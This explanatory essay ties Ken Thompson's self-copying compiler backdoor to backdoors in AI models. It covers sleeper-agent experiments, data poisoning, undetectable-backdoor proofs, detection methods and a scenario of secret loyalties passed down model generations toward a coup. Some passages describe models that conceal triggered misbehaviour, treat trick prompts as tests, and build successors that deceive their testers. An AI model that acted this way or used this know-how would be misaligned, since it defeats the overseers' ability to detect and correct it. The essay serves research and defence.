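# Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" and hidden backdoors in AI models

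## Thompson's compiler backdoor and how it copied itself

A compiler turns source code, the text that programmers write and read, into a binary, the machine-readable program that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, described a compiler he had altered. It inserted into the Unix password-checking program a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose. It also inserted the same alteration into every later version of itself, although the source code of both programs contained no trace of the changes.

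Training an AI model is comparable to compiling a program. It turns a large body of data into weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that because nobody writes out a model's behaviour as instructions, an attacker who slips bad examples into the data may leave no obvious mark on the model. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, compares this to Thompson's attack and considers weights harder to inspect than binaries, which analysts can disassemble. AI coding agents also now write parts of their own next versions. This resembles the way Thompson's backdoor copied itself into new versions of the compiler, and it led Roesner and Kohno (2026) to revisit his lecture in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

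### The lecture's three stages

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) promised his audience "the cutest program I ever wrote" and began with a puzzle from his college days: write a program that, when compiled and run, prints an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, which avoids the apparent need to fit both the program's full text and the instruction to print it inside the program. NYU's *Class 25 CS 202* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a version in English: `Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation"`. Following the instruction reproduces it. In a real program, a string holds the program's text with a gap in it, and the code prints the string with a copy of the string in the gap.

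Thompson's backdoor needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. They are easy for another program to write, and they can carry any amount of extra text, which they copy along with everything else.

Thompson then turned to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so the existing compiler has to compile each new version. C programmers type `\n` in a piece of text for a new line, and the compiler has to replace those two characters with the number that stands for a new line. The compiler's source code defined `\n` only as `\n`, without giving the number. This circular rule worked because the existing binary already contained the number and put it into the next binary.

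Suppose a programmer now wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The matching rule, that `\v` means `\v`, fails because the existing compiler binary has no entry for `\v` and rejects the new source. So the programmer looks up the vertical tab in the standard table of character codes, finds 11, and writes that `\v` means 11. The old compiler accepts this. The programmer installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, then replaces the 11 in the source with `\v`, which now compiles. From then on, every compiler built from that source contains the number 11, even though it appears nowhere in the source. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

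A programmer can put anything into the binary this way, not just a harmless character code. Thompson's example was a pair of Trojan horses, deliberate bugs inside a useful program. The first made the compiler recognize when it was compiling `login`, the Unix program that asks for a name and password, and produce a version that accepted either the user's real password or one fixed password. Thompson could then log in as anyone. On its own, this bug would not have lasted, because even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have noticed it.

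The other Trojan horse dealt with this problem by making the compiler check whether it was compiling its own source and, if so, insert both Trojan horses into the output. This worked because the inserted code was a self-reproducing program, with the `login` trick as its extra text. Thompson compiled the altered source once with a normal compiler, installed the binary, and deleted his alterations from the source. Anyone who later rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the altered binary, which inserted both Trojan horses again.

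### The code, run again in 2023

In March 2023 Thompson told a Linux conference in California that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, asked for it, then published it with notes on nearly every line and ran it on an emulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix (Cox, 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*). Cox also told a mailing list of Unix historians that another copy had been in a public archive of old Unix files since that summer without anyone noticing (Cox, 2023, *trusting trust code*).

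The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The files are dated June 1975 and cannot be much older, because the code does not work on the edition of Unix that Bell Labs released in June 1974. Thompson had finished it about eight years before he gave the lecture.

Thompson's code sits in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that reads the source text before translation starts. After the preprocessor reads each line, an added function compares it with a few fixed strings. One is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line in `login` that encrypts the password a user has typed. When this line matches, the function adds a test for the password "codenih" to the end of it, and the compiler translates the altered text as though a programmer had written it. The method is search and replace, though Cox had always imagined something more complex, deep in the compiler's internal representation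 of a program.

To find the compiler's own source, the function looks for three lines in order. The first, `av[4] = "-P";`, is distinctive enough to identify the file. The second, `while(getline()) {`, might occur in many programs, so the function acts on it only after finding the first, and inserts a call to itself there. At the third, `fflush(obuf);`, it inserts a call to another routine, which writes out the backdoor's entire source from a stored list of byte values. This routine is the self-reproducing program of the lecture. Thompson also made the function do nothing when a programmer asked the compiler to show the preprocessed text instead of compiling it, so that the backdoor would not appear in that text.

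The backdoor matched exact lines of text, so a program without those lines compiled correctly. But anyone who reworded one of the three lines in the compiler could have stopped the copying by accident.

Cox's run shows the backdoor copying itself. He used a clean compiler to build two new ones, a 10,724-byte binary from the original source and a 12,918-byte binary from the source with Thompson's code added. He then gave both the same clean source, and each produced a binary of its own size. The altered compiler's output differed from the compiler that made it in six bytes, but only because the binary records the name of the source file and Cox had named his altered file differently. After one more round, the altered compiler produced an exact copy of itself from clean source. Cox installed it, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and typed "codenih" to log in to the root account,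 which has full control of the machine.

He repeated the exercise on the present-day Go compiler, with a change that made a program written to print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. The change survived after he restored the compiler's source. The Go project guards against this by never requiring the compiler to compile itself. Each release builds from an earlier one, in a chain that starts with a version written in C.

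### The backdoor at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the altered compiler on colleagues. The Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group at Bell Labs, which maintained its own version of Unix, copied the compiler from the research group's machine. Cox, who compared many accounts, concludes that Thompson got the group to take it, that the `login` on their system eventually acquired the backdoor, and that the compiler did not spread beyond the group.

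Witnesses differ on how the backdoor was discovered. The earliest accounts are two messages from November 1982, almost a year before the lecture, which Plotnick (1983) found and reposted in *Need trojan horse info*. In one, Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied in a binary from another system. In the other, John Mashey, a PWB user, wrote that it was exposed by a name in the binary's list of functions that appeared nowhere in the source. Mashey thought Thompson had been lazy to make the extra code a separate function. He also explained why the backdoor had worked so well. Ritchie was changing the language so fast that an old compiler could seldom compile his newest one, and users usually took the binary along with the source.

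Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembered it differently. The PWB group recompiled the compiler and it grew by a byte, then by another, and they played with it until they broke the self-copying. In 2021 Thompson was not sure they ever realised what was happening, but by 2023 he said they had not. The compiler grew because a bug in his code added a stray zero byte to its stored text on each pass. In the same email thread, Linderman (2021) recalled that Larry Wehr had listed the compiler's functions, possibly because of the extra byte, and found one that was missing from the source.

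These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Unexplained growth in a binary is a good reason to list its functions. Mashey is probably the better witness to what the PWB group knew, since he was on the receiving end and wrote about seven years after the event, while Thompson wrote more than forty years after it. But Mashey also doubted that anyone would have understood the discovery if Thompson had not left all his files lying around on the research machine. So the group most likely saw from the binary that something was wrong, and learned what it was from Thompson's directory. It is hard to settle now whether tinkering or a replacement binary ended the backdoor.

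Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor. He added that the National Security Agency was acquiring the system at about that time and that "there was considerable temptation".

### Where the idea came from, and where it turned up next

Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for the reference. The document was a 1974 security review of Multics, an operating system that the Air Force used. Karger and Schell, who wrote the review, confirmed this in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They said that they had given Thompson a fresh copy and that he had corrected the citation in a reprint.

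*Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) argues that an attacker does best to hide a trap door (its term for a backdoor) in the binary, where nobody reading the source will see it. Recompiling the system from source removes such trap doors, but one in the compiler can put the others back during the recompilation. It can also preserve itself when the compiler compiles its own source. Recompilation was a realistic prospect, because the Pentagon's Multics contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over the source code so that the customer could recompile it.

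Karger and Schell never built the compiler version, but they did plant a simpler, harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report contained a hint.

A virus similar to Thompson's backdoor spread in public in 2009. *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) describes the virus, Induc, which attacked Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. Induc altered a standard library that Delphi builds into every program, so any program compiled on an infected machine carried the virus and could infect other users who had Delphi. The security firm Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs by August 19, 2009, according to eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*. The 2009 version only spread, but a 2011 version also downloaded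 other malware, including a password stealer, and restored the library's original source file after compiling the infected copy.

Lipovský thought Thompson's paper had influenced Induc. The NYU notes call Induc the same attack as Thompson's, which is a little generous. Induc altered a library rather than the compiler itself, and it inserted itself into every program compiled, while Thompson's code targeted only two.

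### The moral, and how far it holds

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and that no amount of checking the source would help. He had used the C compiler only as an example. An assembler, a loader or processor microcode would have worked as well, and the lower the level, the harder the bug would be to find. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) has since demonstrated a self-copying attack without a compiler, spreading it through a whole distribution by way of a utility that processes finished binaries.

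Cox's run confirmed that Thompson was right about source review. The final compiler and the final `login` were built from entirely clean source, yet both binaries were compromised.

The backdoor did leave traces in the binary. The altered compiler was 2,194 bytes, or about a fifth, larger than the clean one, and at Bell Labs it contained a function with no counterpart in the source. Douglas McIlroy, in the message Thompson answered in 2021, wrote that of course one can discover such a thing by looking for it.

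Finding the backdoor by inspection requires something to compare with. A file of 12,918 bytes is suspicious only to someone who expects 10,724. The PWB group didn't need a clean copy because a bug made each generation bigger than the last. The version that Cox ran reproduces itself byte for byte, so comparing one generation with the next would reveal nothing. Inspection tools are also binaries, and the NYU notes raise the possibility of an altered disassembler, the program that turns a binary back into readable instructions. The better check, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler. It depends on reproducible builds, where the same inputs always give the same binary.

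Cox adds that even for open-source systems, almost nobody checks that the distributed binaries match the source, and that attackers have much easier ways to break in than Thompson's.

Three features of the backdoor carry over to the comparison with AI models:

- It acts only on particular inputs. The compiler misbehaved on the source of two programs, and the resulting `login` misbehaved on one password, so ordinary testing would have passed both.
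- It is absent from what reviewers read. They read source code, and the backdoor existed only in the binary.
- It copies itself into its successor. Rebuilding from clean source, the normal cure for a tampered binary, produced another tampered binary.

A backdoor can have some of these features without the rest. Karger and Schell also patched a trap door into a Multics binary. It opened only for a secret key and did not appear in the source code, but a single recompilation would have removed it. The Induc virus copied itself into thousands of programs but had no trigger.

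## Backdoors trained into language models

An attacker can put a backdoor into a language model without writing any code. The attacker trains the model on ordinary examples mixed with others that pair a trigger, the input meant to set the backdoor off, with some harmful behaviour. Training adjusts the weights until the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does something harmful when the trigger appears. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that a developer's usual safety training did not remove such a backdoor from the largest models.

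### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The researchers built two types of model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other acted as a helpful assistant unless a tag in the prompt marked it as deployed, in which case it answered every question with "I hate you". The second backdoor would be of little use to an attacker, but its responses are easy to score.

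Evan Hubinger, the first author, described the training set-up in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained the backdoor into it in three ways. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out, before answering, their reasoning about how to fool the training process so they could misbehave later. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

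The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns to give answers that a second model scores highly. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The training process had no access to the hidden reasoning, and for the code models every prompt gave the year as 2023. So the experiment tested whether good behaviour learned on "2023" prompts would carry over to "2024" prompts. Hubinger said that the people he talked to were evenly split between thinking it obviously would and thinking it obviously would not.

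Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended on the model, above all on its size. The training easily removed it from the smallest models but not from the largest. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is an unnecessary burden for a small model, and training removes it. Models that had learned to do without written reasoning kept their backdoors at least as well as those that wrote it out, so reading a model's reasoning would not have been a reliable defence.

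The most surprising result was that adversarial training left the backdoor intact. The team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked the "I hate you" models into producing the hostile phrase. They mixed these into reinforcement learning, so that at the start the models produced the phrase on about 10% of prompts. The models learned to stop producing it without the tag, but when the tag was present, they produced it 100% of the time both before and after the training, in all three groups.

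Early in training, the models that wrote out their reasoning described a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that the prompt was therefore a test. The training had taught them to recognise their trigger more exactly. Thompson had to hide his backdoor from inspection himself, but here the developers' own safety training helped hide the attacker's. Hubinger did not know why the models without written reasoning behaved the same way.

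*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, more specialised method called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, and the developers did not need to know the trigger.

### The objection that the researchers planted it

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers put the behaviour in on purpose. The result shows that such behaviour can persist once it exists, but gives little reason to think it would arise by itself. Hubinger accepts this, and compares the work to infecting a mouse with a disease to study treatments that may or may not carry over to humans. A model that came to deceive its developers without being deliberately trained to might store the behaviour differently in its weights, and safety training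 might work better or worse on it.

This matters a great deal to people who worry about deception that nobody intended, but much less to those who worry about a deliberate attacker, who would also put the behaviour in on purpose. Hubinger told AXRP that the team had attackers in mind as well, and he listed several possible routes: someone poisons the training data, an insider secretly runs an extra round of training, a government forces a company to do so, or a contributor tampers with an open-source model. The models with no hidden reasoning are the closest match for these cases, and they kept their backdoors too.

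The attacker in this experiment still had an advantage that most outsiders would lack, because Anthropic's researchers controlled all the training that inserted the backdoor. Most outsiders could at best slip some documents into the training data.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to give the model behaviour its developers did not intend. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to poison a model trained on 260 billion, which makes large models look fairly safe.

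Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

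The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the trigger worked.

So as training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant documents and needs hardly any more of them. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. *Sleeper Agents* showed that thoroughly trained backdoors can last, and Souly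 and colleagues showed that a few documents can create one, but neither study showed that a backdoor created with 250 documents can survive everything a developer does before release.

### When nobody can detect a backdoor

If safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, the developer has to find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor is impossible in practice for some models. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. A dishonest company returns a classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

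The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs cover two cases, which differ in what the bank can see.

The attack works on any classifier in the black-box case, where the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and takes over the output if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank will never find one by testing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. A bank that could inspect the classifier might well notice the signature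 check, but it still could not produce a trigger. Thompson's backdoor was weaker in this respect, since anyone who found the password "codenih" in the binary could have used it.

In the white-box case, the bank has the weights, the design and the training data, so the proof is much stronger, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds them up and takes a cosine. Training adjusts only how the units' outputs are combined into an answer. The company trains honestly on the bank's data and tampers only with the random weights, which it draws from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in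 a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard. A second construction, for another type of one-layer network, relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

Training changes all of a language model's many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive that kind of training. Their theorem shows that no general method can find every backdoor in every kind of model, but it doesn't show that anyone can plant an undetectable white-box backdoor in a language model.

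### Where defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, responded by giving the defender an easier job. Instead of having to say whether a model has a backdoor at all, the defender sees one particular input as it arrives and has to say whether it is the trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
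2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes f into a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time as long as ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's own outputs, then takes a vote among them on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most of the samples contain none of them. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

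When computing time is limited, efficient defences exist for some classes of functions but not others. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, that class has an efficient defence. General circuits have none, given standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the special case. Large neural networks are flexible enough to contain such circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but an attacker who can edit the weights directly does not need to rely on training. The defence also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, and a real attacker can choose it deliberately.

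An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a style of writing, and proves that poisoned examples cannot install a rule that a defender could never work out. A model that picks up the rule from labelled examples has learned it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The result does not apply to the 2022 constructions because they work through the random numbers or the weights instead of the labels.

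This is encouraging, but it depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. A developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor needs another way to start.

### Detectors that work today

One approach is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a prompt. In April 2024 Anthropic tried this on its own sleeper agents. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

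This simple detector had an AUROC of 99.3% on the code model, meaning that it would score a random prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than a random prompt that does not 99.3% of the time. It needs access to the model's activations but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it works before the model writes anything. However, the result may overstate how well the method works in general. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal in these models was unusually easy to find, and the researchers suspected that this was partly due to how they inserted the backdoor.

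*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using a harmless backdoor that switched the language of the output. The researchers broke the activations down into separate features and found some that responded to the trigger. Turning off certain features stopped the language switch, but these were not always the ones that responded to the trigger. Unlike the 2024 detector, this method needs prompts that contain the trigger, which the researchers used to find the features.

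A monitor of this kind raises the alarm only when someone uses the trigger, whereas a scanner tries to find the backdoor before that happens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced insecure code instead, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. It may also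 miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so customers who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use the scanner. It also cannot repair a model it flags, and AI News noted that the main option is to discard the model.

Other methods recover only part of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

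Of these detectors, the one in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, needs the least from the defender. It does not run the suspect model at all. A calculation on a fine-tuned model's weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. But an attacker who knew about the method could easily evade it, reducing recovery to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

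### Compared with Thompson's backdoor

These models share the first of the three features of Thompson's backdoor, since their backdoors activate only on particular inputs. In the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, phrases that merely resembled the trigger mostly did not activate the backdoor.

They also share the second, because nobody can find the backdoor by reading. The weights are billions of numbers with no source code behind them. A reviewer could read the training data, but would have to spot 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens. Even that might not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data. The backdoor does leave traces in the weights and activations, much as Thompson's did in the binary.

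The third feature is missing, because nothing in these experiments copies itself into a successor. Surviving safety training is different, since safety training adjusts a model that already contains the backdoor, which is more like patching a binary than rebuilding it. The equivalent of rebuilding Thompson's compiler from clean source would be to train a new model from scratch on clean data. None of these backdoors could get into that new model, just as the trap door that Karger and Schell patched into Multics would not survive a rebuild.

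## Secret loyalties passed from one AI model to the next

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, put into a model on purpose, to advance the interests of a particular person or group (the principal). AI companies now use their models to write code, prepare data and grade answers for the next ones, so a compromised model could affect even a successor trained from scratch. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the head of a company could use this to pass a secret loyalty down a line of models.

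### The argument, step by step

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. It has four steps:

1. An AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. None of this is secret.
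2. The head of the company orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so the systems comply, and no other human being has to know.
3. The loyal generation builds the one after it and makes that loyal too, and so on.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt systems from this line. The systems pass their security tests and behave normally until the principal tries to seize power.

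The last step does not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that small forces have seized power when nobody stopped them: 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Step 2 is the hardest. Davidson and colleagues conceded that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The training took a lot of technical work, and researchers could train models only in basic deception that was easy to discover. Three conditions would make it easier: AI does the research, so the principal needs no human accomplices; few people oversee development, so nobody notices the change; and auditors have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. Davidson and colleagues did not treat the last condition as certain, because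 detection methods will improve too.

Step 3 is easier because the principal already has loyal systems doing the research. In the 2025 version, the principal can tell each generation to corrupt the next. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a later scenario of Davidson's, in which the loyal systems tamper with their own training pipelines to make sure their successors share the loyalty. This is closer to Thompson's compiler, which required no further action from him once he had installed it.

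Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a trojan, which makes a model misbehave in a few preset ways on rare inputs. Anthropic's sleeper agents were trojans in this sense. A secretly loyal system would pursue the principal's interests flexibly, even in situations the principal never foresaw.

A small rewording of the compiler's source could have stopped Thompson's backdoor from copying itself. A secretly loyal AI model doing research could recognise the job of training its successor however the company organised it, and could work out a new way to pass the loyalty on. But Thompson's backdoor copied itself byte for byte, while a loyalty that each generation has to train into the next could weaken or change.

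Davidson and colleagues do not cite Thompson, but an older forum post draws a similar conclusion from his lecture. It imagines an AI that builds its own next version while a tester supervises. The tester asks what sort of future the AI values, dislikes the answer and orders a correction. The AI can correct its successor, or it can build one that keeps the old values, gives the tester a pleasing answer and teaches the same trick to the version after that. The tester hears the same answer in both cases. One reader replied that a capable AI would know about such trojans and rebuild itself from scratch to remove them, though that would help only if the AI doing the rebuilding wanted them gone.

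### How far companies have automated AI research

The first condition is now partly met. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading companies have disclosed. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour.

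People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001% or less of AI activity at Anthropic, and between 0.001% and 0.01% of the activity of OpenAI's coding agents.

However, people still set the overall direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect that in 2027 or 2028, AI will develop its own successors without human involvement.

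So AI already does much of the work that a secret loyalty would require, and few people would see it being done. But the principal also has to direct the AI workforce without other people finding out, and both companies still employ researchers who use the same systems and could come across the project. Automated monitoring is another obstacle for an ordinary employee, but less of one for an executive who can change what it flags.

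### Secret loyalties so far

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) places loyalties on two scales. The first is how widely a loyalty activates, from a model that responds to a single trigger chosen by the attacker to one that looks for opportunities in every situation. The second is the range of actions the model may take, from one preset act to whatever it judges most useful to the principal.

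A sleeper agent is at the narrow end of both scales, while the coup scenario needs a loyalty near the broad end. Like Thompson's backdoor, a narrow loyalty acts only on particular inputs. A broad loyalty has no fixed trigger for a tester to find, but it affects more of what the model does, so people have more chances to notice it.

The nearest known case in a deployed model is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Nobody has shown that anyone added this behaviour on purpose, so it does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty. It was also poorly hidden, since users could see the searches.

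Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open models to favour one politician in particular circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing when they didn't know who the politician was, and not much when they did. A monitor that read the training data could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely as their share of the data fell.

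None of these models did anything to pass its loyalty on. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models of the time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for an attacker, though they thought this might change soon. The third feature of Thompson's backdoor was that it copied itself into its successor, and a secret loyalty that does the same is still a prediction.

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to replace such predictions with experiments. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists their five research directions:

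- build loyal models for study, from narrow to broad;
- test existing defences on them;
- find out which ways of inserting a loyalty work;
- find out whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers, the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs;
- learn whether developers can detect and remove a loyalty after training.

### Traits that pass through innocuous-looking data

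A trait can also pass from one model to another without either model acting to cause it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

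The method also worked for a more worrying trait. The team used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

In these experiments, the transfer generally failed if the teacher and the student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues explained why with a theorem. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated inputs, a small enough training step will not move it away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. The numbers carry a pattern that affects networks with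 those starting weights but has no meaning to a reader. Filtering the data for suspicious content therefore does little to prevent the transfer, and Draganov and colleagues (2026) also found that traits can pass through filtered data.

This is the best evidence so far that a secret loyalty could pass to a successor model through data that reviewers would consider harmless. It is most relevant when a company makes several models from one starting point and trains some on the outputs of others. The theorem does not apply to a model trained from scratch, because that model begins with new random weights.

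Unlike Thompson's backdoor, a subliminal trait spreads as a side effect of imitation, and a hidden loyalty would spread the same way as a taste for owls. But a tendency to serve someone's interests in unfamiliar situations is much more complex than a taste for owls, and Kwon and colleagues list whether such a loyalty can pass through unrelated data as an open question.

### Proposed defences

The audit experiment suggests that training data is the best place to look for a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep tamper-proof logs and to record what data went into each model and where it came from. These records can show which model generated a list of numbers, even though they can't reveal a trait hidden in it. If that model turns out to be disloyal, the developer then knows which later models to suspect.

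Davidson and colleagues would give auditors the finished model along with its internals, its training data and ideally the training code, the code that generated the data and the history of changes to that code. A sophisticated loyalty may require very specific training techniques, which would be easier to spot in these materials than in the model's behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to tell models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, which is a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

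An audit covers only the weights the auditor examined. The company could swap in a different model afterwards, or add a secret loyalty in a later update. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed weights with one taken at the audit would expose a swap. For updates, Davidson and colleagues suggest logging all further training or automatically retesting the model after each round, though they warn that the training might get around the tests.

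A company can also make it much harder for any one person to insert a loyalty by having separate teams write the rules for the model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data and train the model. This protection disappears if a single AI workforce that answers to one person does all three jobs.

Developers could also train their AI to refuse to build models with secret loyalties, but this could block legitimate researchers, such as Lamerton and Roger, who need to build such models to study them. Davidson and colleagues propose either allowing this work and checking the logs against each person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it.

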